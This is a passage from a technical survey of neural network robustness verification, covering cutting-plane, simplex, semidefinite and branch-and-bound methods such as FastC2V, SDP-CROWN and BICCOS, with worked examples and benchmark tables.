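This finds the lowest limit because choosing I and h is a knapsack problem in which the last item may be split. The knapsack has capacity ℓ(∅), the pre-activation with every input at its high end. Input i takes up space ai and adds ai·ti to the limit, so the inputs with the smallest ti add the least per unit of space, and h fills whatever space remains. Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n·log n, but a weighted-median algorithm finds the cut-off in linear time without a full sort.

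In the example, the triangle relaxation reaches its bound of 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y1 = y2 = 1.5. For the first neuron, t1 = 1 and t2 = 1/2, so x2 enters I first and lowers ℓ(I) from 2 to 0. Adding x1 would lower it to −2, so h = x1. The resulting inequality is y1 ≤ x2 + 1 = 1, which y1 = 1.5 violates. The same steps give y2 ≤ 1 − x2 = 1 for the second neuron. Adding these two inequalities lowers the bound from 3 to 2 in a single round.

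### Two verifiers from 2020

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this procedure. One of them, OptC2V, uses linear programming. To compute each bound, it solves the triangle relaxation, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds in total.

FastC2V first computes a bound by back-substitution with DeepPoly's lines, then runs forward through the network to recover the neuron values that produce this bound. Wherever these values violate an inequality, it replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality. It then repeats the back-substitution and keeps the better of the two bounds.

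FastC2V keeps only one upper line per neuron, so its result can depend on which values it recovers. In the example, the first bound is x1 + 2, which reaches its maximum of 3 at x1 = 1 for any x2. If FastC2V recovers x2 = 0, it replaces both lines and gets a bound of 2. If it recovers x2 = 1, it replaces only the line for y2, and the bound stays at 3 until a second iteration. De Palma and colleagues point out that FastC2V may give looser bounds than the full triangle relaxation.

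The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified as robust, with the average seconds per image in brackets. FastC2V ran for one iteration. The last column shows the number of correctly classified images on which an attack failed, which is an upper limit for any verifier.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle, linear program | OptC2V | kPoly | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
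| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (51) | 429 (137) | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19) | 223 (386) | 384 (759) | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25) | 344 (218) | 601 (403) | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57) | 307 (2,825) | 528 (3,451) | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23) | 436 (55) | 347 | 746 |
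| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16) | 743 (25) | 771 (102) | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15) | 373 (38) | 398 (105) | 399 | 482 |

On six of the seven networks, FastC2V verified more images than the linear program with complete triangles, in less than half the time. Choosing one upper line well was therefore often more effective than solving the triangle relaxation exactly. The exception was the large convolutional network, the only one with certified training.

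OptC2V verified more images than kPoly on five networks, but the kPoly figures come from the kPoly paper's 2019 experiments. DeepPoly verified 711 images on the large convolutional network in those experiments and 652 in the OptC2V experiments, so small differences between OptC2V and kPoly are weak evidence that one is better. OptC2V still left many images undecided, including 383 on the network with nine layers of 200 neurons that had neither a proof nor a successful attack.

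### Solving the relaxation with an active set

OptC2V took almost an hour per image on that network, mostly because general-purpose linear programming solvers scale badly. De Palma and colleagues instead solve the Lagrangian dual problem, where any choice of nonnegative penalties gives a valid bound. Each inequality has one penalty, and setting it to zero has the same effect as leaving the inequality out, so the verifier never needs to store most of them.

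Their solver, Active Set, begins with the triangle's inequalities and improves their penalties by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. At regular intervals, it finds the most violated inequalities and adds their penalties to the set it optimises. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Active Set reached better average bounds than a commercial solver that added one inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. A second solver, Saddle Point, stores only certain sums of the penalties, so its memory use doesn't grow as it uses more inequalities. It gave weaker bounds than Active Set when both had little time to run.

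They also tested the bounds inside a branch-and-bound verifier, on 100 robustness properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table compares their solver for the triangle relaxation with 100 iterations of Active Set.

| Network | ReLUs | Triangle: time, subproblems, timeouts | Active Set: time, subproblems, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 827 s, 68,582, 19% | 422 s, 9,472, 7% |
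| Wide | 6,244 | 534 s, 35,877, 12% | 170 s, 1,873, 3% |
| Deep | 6,756 | 253 s, 9,347, 4% | 227 s, 2,302, 2% |

The tighter bounds cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 4 to 19, although each subproblem took longer. Spending more time on each bound did not always make verification faster. When the verifier used triangle bounds for easy subproblems and Active Set for hard ones, raising the number of iterations from 100 to 1,650 made it slower on all three networks. The benchmark also favours tight relaxations, because its creators tuned each perturbation size to make the property difficult to verify.

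All these results date from 2020 and 2021. In their 2026 account of leading verifiers, Kern and colleagues emphasise bound propagation with optimised slopes, and it is unclear whether any of these verifiers also uses the inequalities over input boxes. One practical obstacle is that each inequality applies only some of a neuron's weights, so De Palma and colleagues had to write a special version of the convolution operation.

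### When the inputs are not independent

The relaxation is the tightest possible for a neuron whose inputs vary independently in a box. The inputs to the first layer vary this way when the input set is an ℓ∞ ball. In later layers, the inputs are outputs of other neurons, which all depend on the same image.

De Palma and colleagues give an example with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and a first layer of

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1),  h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1).

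The values h1 and h2 lie in [0, 1] and [0, 3]. A neuron in the next layer has pre-activation h2 − 2·h1, whose maximum over this box is 3, at h1 = 0 and h2 = 3. But h2 is 3 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, and then h1 is 1. The true maximum is 2, and a linear program with triangle relaxations for the first layer gives an upper bound of 2.25.

Anderson and colleagues' original formulation takes the pre-activation interval from the box, so it uses 3 instead of 2.25. This can make it looser than the triangle relaxation. In the example, the true minimum of the network's final output is −1. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.2273, and the original formulation gives −1.2857. De Palma and colleagues fix this by computing the pre-activation intervals separately and keeping the triangle's constraints alongside the new ones. The combined relaxation is never looser than the triangle, but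 its additional inequalities must still allow every combination of h1 and h2 in the box.

### Inputs in a simplex

A box describes some input sets poorly. *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies inputs that are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. This set is a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Its corners are the origin and the points where one input is 1 and the rest are 0.

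Over a simplex, the tightest relaxation needs only one upper inequality per neuron:

y ≤ ReLU(b) + Σ xi·(ReLU(wi + b) − ReLU(b)).

Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of its corners in exactly one way, so the upper bound at that point is the same weighted average of the outputs at the corners. For y = ReLU(3·x1 + x2 − 1), this gives y ≤ 2·x1. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the bound is 0, which is exact, while the triangle relaxation allows values up to 2/3. A box has many more corners, and the corresponding construction divides it into exponentially many simplices.

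To use the formula in later layers, the verifier needs an upper bound on the sum of each layer's outputs. This sum is a convex function of the layer's inputs, so its maximum over a simplex is at a corner. The verifier evaluates the layer at every corner, takes the largest sum and rescales the outputs so that they sum to at most 1. Bounding the sum preserves a relation between neurons that a separate interval for each neuron would lose.

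One application is the ℓ1 ball, in which the absolute changes to all pixels add up to at most ε. Singh, Kumar and colleagues added the new upper limit to a bound propagation method with adjustable slopes, and ran the method with and without it for the same time, about 0.04 seconds per image. The new limit raised certified accuracy from 31.0% to 44.6% on an MNIST network with ε = 0.35, and by 2.6 to 14.4 percentage points on six CIFAR-10 networks. The MNIST network classified 98.2% of the images correctly under attack, so a large gap remains between that figure and its certified accuracy.

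The other application is text that a network represents by the average of its word vectors. The shares of the words in the text form a point in a simplex, so a verifier can cover every text over a vocabulary at once. The test used classifiers that recognise ten kinds of food from a photo and a recipe, and the attacker could replace the whole recipe. For one adversarially trained classifier, the new limit raised certified accuracy from 17.9% to 42.2%, while accuracy under attack was 84.7%. Its accuracy on unaltered recipes was 86.3%, slightly below the 87.8% of a network that used only the photos, so it may have become robust largely by ignoring the text.

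## Semidefinite relaxations

The inequalities in the previous section relate a neuron to its own inputs but let those inputs vary independently within a box. A semidefinite relaxation relates every pair of quantities in the network by adding a variable for each pair's product. On the example network, it bounds f by 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is above the true maximum of 2 but low enough to prove that f stays below 2.5. Large networks require much more computation because the number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons. SDP-CROWN and its 2026 successor avoid most of this computation by deriving linear bounds from the semidefinite relaxation and passing them through the network as CROWN does.

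### Replacing products by variables

The equation y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y(y − z) = 0

The third condition forces y to be either 0 or z, and the first two require it to be the larger. An interval constraint can also be written as a quadratic condition, since x lies in [l, u] exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. For [−1, 1], this is x² ≤ 1. The verification problem then consists of linear and quadratic conditions, and only the products of variables make it hard.

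Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used semidefinite programming to certify networks with one hidden layer. Later that year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, gave a relaxation for any ReLU network:

1. Collect the number 1, the inputs and the outputs of all neurons in a vector v.
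2. Form the matrix M = vvᵀ, whose entries are the products of all pairs. Each quadratic condition is linear in these entries. If z = x1 + x2, for example, y(y − z) = 0 says that the entry for y·y equals the entry for y·x1 plus the entry for y·x2.
3. A matrix of the form vvᵀ has rank one and is positive semidefinite. Drop the rank condition, which is not convex, and keep the other, which is.

M is called the moment matrix because its entries can be read as averages. For any positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in the top left corner, there is a random vector v such that each entry of the matrix is the average product of two entries of v. The relaxation therefore replaces a single state of the network with a mixture of states, and the quadratic conditions only have to hold on average over the mixture.

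Positive semidefiniteness means that, for every linear combination of the entries of v, the average of its square is at least the square of its average. The combination can include any number of neurons from any layers, so this one condition imposes infinitely many inequalities, which together couple all pairs. For example, raising the entry for y1·x2 limits the values that the entries for y2·x2 and y1·y2 can take.

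### The bound on the example network

Adding the quadratic conditions for the two neurons of the example and rearranging gives

(y1 + y2 − x1)² + (y1 − y2 − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

The corresponding entries of the moment matrix satisfy the same relation. The average of the second square is nonnegative, so the average of the first is at most 2, and the average of y1 + y2 − x1 is at most √2. Since x1 is at most 1, f = y1 + y2 is at most 1 + √2.

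This excludes the point where the triangle relaxation reached its bound of 3. With x1 = 1 and y1 = y2 = 1.5, the first square alone would be 4.

The relaxation cannot do better than 1 + √2, because an equal mixture of two states attains this value. Both states have x1 = 1 and y1 + y2 = 1 + √2. One has x2 = y1 − y2 = 1 and the other has x2 = y1 − y2 = −1. Averaging the products gives this moment matrix:

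| | 1 | x1 | x2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| y1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| y2 | 1.21 | 1.21 | −0.50 | 1.21 | 1.71 |

The network cannot produce either state. At x2 = 1, the pre-activations are 2 and 0, but the outputs are about 1.71 and 0.71. The product y1(y1 − z1) is −0.5 in this state and 0.5 in the other, so its average is 0 and the relaxation allows the mixture.

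Rewriting the ReLU condition as (y − z/2)² = (z/2)² shows that the slack arises because a larger average for z² allows a larger y. Positive semidefiniteness bounds the average of a square from below, but only the input range bounds it from above. In the matrix above, for example, x2 averages 0 while x2² averages 1.

### Adding the triangle and splitting the matrix by layer

The basic relaxation can be looser than the triangle. For a single neuron with input z in [−1, 3], the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75 at z = 0, while the moment matrix allows outputs up to √3/2, about 0.87. The two relaxations agree only if the interval extends equally far on both sides of zero, as it does in the earlier example.

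Batten and colleagues therefore added the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program in their 2021 method, LayerSDP. They also replaced the single large matrix with one for each pair of consecutive layers, since each ReLU condition involves only a neuron and the layer before it. Neighbouring matrices must agree on the entries for the layer they share. According to Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, the smaller matrices give the same bound as the large one, so LayerSDP is never looser than the original relaxation. On the example, LayerSDP also gives 1 + √2, because there is only one hidden layer and the mixture above satisfies both triangles.

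The savings depend on depth. For a network with ten layers of 100 values each, including the input layer, the single matrix has 1,001 rows, whereas the nine smaller ones have 201 rows each. If the work grows with the cube of the number of rows, using the smaller matrices reduces it by a factor of about 14. But a wide layer still produces a large matrix.

According to Lan and colleagues, *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the semidefinite relaxation can be exact with one hidden layer but becomes loose with several. The relaxation also relies on intervals for the hidden neurons, which usually come from bound propagation because computing each interval with its own semidefinite program would take too long.

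### Solving large semidefinite programs

General-purpose solvers use interior-point methods, whose work per step grows with the cube of the matrix size. They also need a lot of memory, since a single matrix for a network of 65,000 neurons would have more than 4 billion entries. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

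One remedy is a first-order solver, which improves a bound by taking gradient steps instead of solving large systems of equations. Dathathri and colleagues built a memory-efficient verifier of this kind in 2020.

Low-rank solvers instead write M as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. If M has 1,000 rows and Y has two columns, Y has 2,000 entries compared with M's million, and the product is automatically positive semidefinite. The new problem is not convex, however, so the solver may stop at a local optimum that is not the worst value in the relaxation. For the verification to be sound, the solver must also find a certificate, which is a set of multipliers for the constraints that proves no feasible matrix gives a worse value.

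A third way to save time is to solve fewer problems. With one semidefinite program per wrong class, a thousand-class classifier needs 999 for each image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one. They add a variable βj for each wrong class, which is 1 for the wrong class with the highest logit and 0 for the others, and subtract Σ βj·logitj from the right class's logit. The last moment matrix includes the products of βj with the neurons. The exact version of this problem has the same optimum as the worst of the separate problems, but its relaxation can mix several classes, so they add inequalities that limit the mixing. They also remove the stable neurons, whose ReLUs need no quadratic condition.

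### Requiring products to be nonnegative

In the mixture that attains 1 + √2, the product (y1 − z1)(1 + x2) averages about −0.29, even though both factors are nonnegative in a real network. Requiring this product and its symmetric counterpart, (y2 − z2)(1 − x2), to be nonnegative lowers the bound on f from about 2.41 to √10 − 1, or about 2.16.

A doubly non-negative relaxation imposes every condition of this type. It describes the network using only nonnegative variables, which are y and y − z for each neuron and the distances from each input to the ends of its interval. The moment matrix must then be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. In the example, the other sign conditions do not improve the bound, which remains about 2.16.

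Brown and colleagues proved in 2022 that to get the exact value, the matrix has to be completely positive, meaning that it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B without negative entries. The resulting problem is convex but still hard to solve, because even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. In their experiments, leaving out the sign conditions produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴.

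Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, apply a low-rank solver with two columns to the doubly non-negative relaxation. Optimality is harder to certify for this relaxation than for the basic one. The basic relaxation typically has unique multipliers, so a verifier can compute them directly and check whether they prove optimality. The sign conditions in the doubly non-negative relaxation allow many sets of multipliers, and the set that the solver returns may not prove optimality even when another would. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid sets for the one that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of a certificate matrix. If this eigenvalue is at least zero, the solution is optimal.

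They tested networks with random weights, starting with 100 that had two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. On these, the low-rank solver found the exact answer 95% of the time, while the basic relaxation left large gaps. Across wider and deeper versions, the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the low-rank solver reached its optimum in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture.

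These networks are tiny, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is also usually exact for larger, trained ones. An interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The low-rank solver avoids this memory problem, but searching for a certificate still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original relaxation, so the complete method will not scale until that step is faster.

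### Higher orders and case splitting

One can also look at a semidefinite bound as an algebraic proof. For the example network, the ReLU conditions imply

√2 − (f − x1) = [(f − x1 − √2)² + (y1 − y2 − x2)² + (1 − x1²) + (1 − x2²)] / (2√2).

Every term on the right is a square or is nonnegative on the input box, so f − x1 is at most √2. A sum-of-squares relaxation searches for proofs like this one. At order d, the polynomials have degree at most 2d, so the proof above has order 1. Under mild conditions the bounds converge to the true maximum as the order increases, but the number of unknown coefficients grows rapidly.

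In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) identify networks for which the order-2 relaxation is exact. They draw a graph connecting any two unstable neurons that share an input. If no neuron has more than one neighbour, the problem splits into single neurons and pairs, which the verifier can handle in small, separate blocks. The proof also requires each pair to depend on its shared inputs through the same linear combination, up to a factor, and imposes a condition on the intervals.

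The example network passes the first test but fails the second, since its neurons combine the shared inputs as x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Fully connected image classifiers fail both tests by a wide margin, because every first-layer neuron shares its inputs with every other. The theorem is therefore mainly a step towards understanding when small blocks suffice.

Lan and colleagues tighten LayerSDP by bounding the averages of squares. They show that each ReLU condition is a combination of squares in which at most one, t², has a negative sign. The relaxation loses precision when the average of t² exceeds the square of t's average. If t lies in [l, u], then t² is at most (l + u)t − lu, the straight line joining the ends of the parabola. Adding this bound limits the gap between the two quantities to (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval cuts the largest possible gap to a quarter. They combine the tighter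 relaxation with branch-and-bound and prove that this method can, in principle, converge to the exact answer. Each branch still requires solving a semidefinite program.

### SDP-CROWN: linear bounds over a ball

Semidefinite relaxations are especially useful for ℓ2 perturbations, because an ℓ2 bound is a single linear condition on the moment matrix. If the inputs of the example network range over the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 instead of the square, the earlier argument gives f − x1 ≤ 1 and therefore f ≤ 2, a bound that is exact.

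CROWN gives a looser bound on this disc. Each pre-activation lies in [−√2, √2], so the upper lines of the two neurons add up to x1 + √2, and the bound is 1 + √2. This equals the semidefinite bound over the square only by coincidence. CROWN does use the disc when it substitutes back to the input, but the bound is loose because the ReLU lines must be valid for every combination of pre-activations in a box.

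SDP-CROWN keeps the back-substitution but requires the lines to be valid only on a ball. Suppose the pre-activations z of a layer lie in a ball with centre m and radius ρ, and the verifier needs a lower bound on c·ReLU(z). For any vector of slopes g and any λ > 0, Chiu and colleagues prove that every z in the ball satisfies

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½·[λ(ρ² − ‖m‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where φi is the smallest of ci − gi − λmi, gi + λmi and 0.

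They derive the formula from the dual of a semidefinite program, but there is a shorter way to check it:

1. Start with c·ReLU(z) − g·z and add (λ/2)(‖z − m‖² − ρ²). The added term is at most 0 inside the ball, so it can only lower the expression.
2. The new expression is a sum with one term per neuron and a constant. Each term is one parabola for positive zi and another for negative zi.
3. Minimise each term separately. The minimum is −φi²/(2λ) plus a constant, and adding these minima gives the formula.

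The parameter λ sets the penalty for distance from the centre. All the neurons share λ, which links them even though the minimisation is done separately for each one. A full semidefinite program needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons, while SDP-CROWN adds only λ. Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune it by gradient steps together with alpha-CROWN's slopes.

If the centre is at zero, the offset with the best λ is −ρ times the Euclidean length of φ. With the same slopes, alpha-CROWN's offset is −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of φ's entries. This sum can be up to √n times the length, reaching that maximum when all entries are equal, which explains the gain of up to √n.

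In the example, the unit disc of inputs becomes a disc of pre-activations with radius √2. To bound f from above, the verifier applies the formula to −f, with c = (−1, −1) and g = (−1/2, −1/2). Both entries of φ are then −1/2. Alpha-CROWN's offset is −√2, while SDP-CROWN's is −1, which is smaller in magnitude by the full factor of √2. SDP-CROWN's offset gives f ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

Chiu and colleagues prove that their offset is the best possible for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. They rely on experiments for deeper networks and other centres. The verifier can get a ball for each layer by multiplying the previous ball's radius by the largest factor by which the layer's weights stretch any vector. The product of these factors over all layers bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly its output can change.

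The largest network tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier called ConvLarge, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. With ρ = 8/255, 72.5% of 200 images survived an attack. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the 200, taking 73 seconds per image. Alpha-CROWN certified 2.5%. BICCOS, a verifier that adds case splitting and cutting planes to bound propagation, certified 6% and took 282 seconds per image.

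These figures partly reflect the choice of networks. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to have small Lipschitz constants, and the much simpler method of multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5% on ConvLarge in about a second. SDP-CROWN certified 16 percentage points more.

A full semidefinite relaxation can still be much tighter. On a small MNIST network with ρ = 1, a low-rank solver certified 53% of the images and took 0.3 hours per image, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% and took 2.5 seconds. The low-rank solver was too slow for all the other networks.

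### Keeping the shape of the pre-activation set

SDP-CROWN is much weaker on networks that lack small Lipschitz constants, as most do. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to geometric loss, which occurs when the verifier encloses the pre-activations in too large a set, and functional loss, which occurs when its linear bound is not the best one for that set. Alpha-CROWN has no functional loss on its boxes, but the boxes can be far too large. SDP-CROWN uses smaller sets but can incur both losses.

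The geometric loss arises because a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinate axes. If the example network's second input had a tenth of its current effect, so that z1 = x1 + x2/10 and z2 = x1 − x2/10, the unit disc would become an ellipse along the diagonal with a half-length of √2 and a half-width of √2/10. The enclosing ellipse would be a circle of radius √2, which is ten times too wide perpendicular to the diagonal.

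```
 z2
  |        . - ~ ~ ~ - .
  |      .             / .
  |     .           / /   .
  |    .          / /      .     circle: the enclosure
  |    .        / /        .     thin strip: the values
  |    .      / /          .     the network can take
  |     .   / /           .
  |      . /             .
  |        ' - . _ . - '
  +---------------------------- z1
```

In general, the excess width is the condition number of the suitably rescaled weight matrix, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. The enclosure therefore becomes arbitrarily loose as the weights become ill-conditioned. In the example, the enclosure discards the fact that z1 and z2 are almost equal.

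Affine-image SDP-CROWN retains this fact by adding the constraint z = Wx + b, where x lies in the ellipsoid from the previous layer. If the input set is a ball, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. In later layers, the constraint adds no error beyond what is already in the previous layer's set.

To reduce the functional loss, the new method also optimises the slopes g freely, whereas SDP-CROWN uses the slopes that alpha-CROWN computed for a box. When the ball is not centred at zero, a slope computed for the box may prevent the bound from improving even though the ball is smaller.

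Deriving a linear bound with the new constraint requires a number σ at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix A, built from the weights and the multipliers. Imposing this exactly would bring back a large semidefinite program. SDP-CROWN used a cheap but crude estimate based on how far the weights can stretch a vector. The new method uses scaled diagonal dominance, which requires for every row i that

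σ ≥ Aii + Σj≠i (lj/li)·|Aij|,

where the scales l can be any positive numbers. For instance, the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (3, 9) has a largest eigenvalue of 10. With equal scales, the two rows give 4 and 12, so σ has to be 12. With scales of 1 and 3, both rows give 10, which is exact. The verifier tunes the scales along with everything else.

This works well for convolutional layers, where each output depends on a small patch of the image. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, an input interacts only with others in the surrounding 5 by 5 square. Most entries of A are therefore zero, and a graphics processor can compute the rest in parallel.

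The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, under ℓ2 perturbations. Unlike the other five networks, the first two come from the SDP-CROWN paper and have small Lipschitz constants. "With splitting" means the new bounds run inside a branch-and-bound verifier. This verifier and BICCOS each had 150 seconds per problem.

| Network | ρ | Alpha-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With splitting | Survived attack |
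|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
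| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

On the last five networks, the affine-image method without splitting certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more than the best earlier verifier. With splitting, the gain was 27 to 63.5 points. Multiplying the layers' stretch factors certified nothing on any of these networks. The affine-image method took 4 to 25 seconds per image without splitting and 7 to 49 seconds with it, while BICCOS took more than 100 seconds.

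For these five networks, Chiu and colleagues applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer. They added the new components one at a time, starting with slope optimisation, then the affine image, then the scales, and each tightened the bounds further. On the networks with small Lipschitz constants, they kept SDP-CROWN's balls, which were already nearly tight, and the gains without splitting were only 2 to 11.5 points.

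One result conflicts with the 2025 paper. On the fully connected MNIST network, an attack left 50.5% of images correctly classified, yet the low-rank solver had certified 53% with the same radius. A sound verifier cannot certify an image that an attack causes the network to misclassify, so either the experiments differed or one of the figures is wrong. The discrepancy does not affect the five networks used to support the main claim, but it makes the 53% a less reliable measure of how much precision SDP-CROWN gives up for speed.

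## Cutting planes and case splitting

A semidefinite relaxation links all pairs of neurons within one convex set. Branch-and-bound instead recovers dependencies by dividing the inputs into cases in which some neurons are linear and bounding each case separately. On the example network, three cases are enough to show that f is at most 2. In larger networks, the number of cases can double with every neuron the verifier splits. Leading verifiers therefore also use cutting planes, linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations from the relaxation without creating new cases.

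### Splitting a neuron into two cases

Branch-and-bound keeps a list of unproved cases, which at first contains only the whole input set. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and bound the output with a fast relaxation.
2. If the bound proves the property, drop the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the bound is worst. If the real output violates the property, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
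4. If it does not, choose an unstable neuron and add two cases to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

The property holds if the list becomes empty. A verifier can also split the input ranges, which works well for networks with few inputs. For a 784-pixel image, however, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes.

Fixing a neuron's sign removes its relaxation error, because its output is then exactly z or 0. It also restricts the inputs, and through them every other neuron. The table shows the cases for the example network, with triangle upper lines for the neurons still unstable.

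| Case | Upper bound on f | Maximum over the input box |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3·x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 | 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

Splitting on z1 alone leaves one case with a bound of 3. At x1 = x2 = 1, the first neuron now has its true output of 2, but z2 is 0 there, and the second neuron's triangle still allows an output of 1. Splitting this case on z2 removes the error and gives three cases, each with a bound of 2.

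### Multipliers for the split constraints

In the table, the split constraints improve the bounds only by making neurons linear. In general they improve the bounds further, and beta-CROWN includes them in bound propagation by giving each one a multiplier β ≥ 0.

Suppose the example network had a third neuron with pre-activation z3 = x1 + x2/2. Over the input box, z3 can reach 1.5. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the term −β·z1 is never negative, so adding it gives a valid upper bound:

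z3 ≤ z3 − β·z1 = (1 − β)·x1 + (1/2 − β)·x2 ≤ |1 − β| + |1/2 − β|.

With β = 0, the bound is still 1.5. Any β from 1/2 to 1 gives the exact bound, 0.5. Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers by gradient steps together with alpha-CROWN's slopes.

The multipliers are also necessary for completeness. Once a verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case, but the bounds are exact only if the verifier also enforces the split constraints. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues point out in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) that this completeness holds only for piecewise linear activation functions.

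### Choosing the neuron to split

The best neuron to split is not always the one with the widest interval, because a wide triangle can add little error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example with two neurons that affect the output equally and have intervals [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. At the input where the bound fails, their pre-activations are 8 and 0. There, the first triangle can overestimate the output by up to 1 and the second by up to 2, so the second neuron is the better one to split.

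Their method finds this input without solving a linear program. Bound propagation has already produced a linear bound in terms of the inputs, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner of the input box is the worst point. The method scores each neuron by its error at that point and its effect on the bound. Li and colleagues built it into α,β-CROWN and report smaller search trees and shorter running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

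### Adding cuts to bound propagation

A cut is a constraint that removes part of the relaxation but no combination of values that the network can produce. The joint constraints from the earlier sections are cuts. In the example, the k-ReLU inequality implies y1 + y2 ≤ 2, and this cut alone proves the property without any case splits.

Cuts can enter bound propagation in the same way as split constraints. For a multiplier γ between 0 and 1,

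f ≤ y1 + y2 + γ(2 − y1 − y2) = (1 − γ)(y1 + y2) + 2γ ≤ 3 − γ,

where the last step uses the triangle bound of 3. Setting γ = 1 gives 2. The GCP-CROWN component of α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes to tighten bounds during branch-and-bound.

The verifier still has to find useful cuts. BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives them from relationships between neurons in cases that the verifier has already proved. The example shows why such cases are informative:

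- Let s1 and s2 be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.
- Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which both neurons are active. No counterexample can then have both active, so every counterexample satisfies s1 + s2 ≤ 1.
- Each output is at most its upper limit times its state, so y1 ≤ 2·s1 and y2 ≤ 2·s2.
- Adding these gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2(s1 + s2) ≤ 2, so no counterexample with f ≥ 2.5 can exist.

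Proving one case has therefore settled the other three. The argument also works when s1 and s2 are fractional, as they are in a convex relaxation. Cuts that involve few neurons are the most useful, because a cut obtained by fixing ten neurons excludes only one of their 1,024 state combinations.

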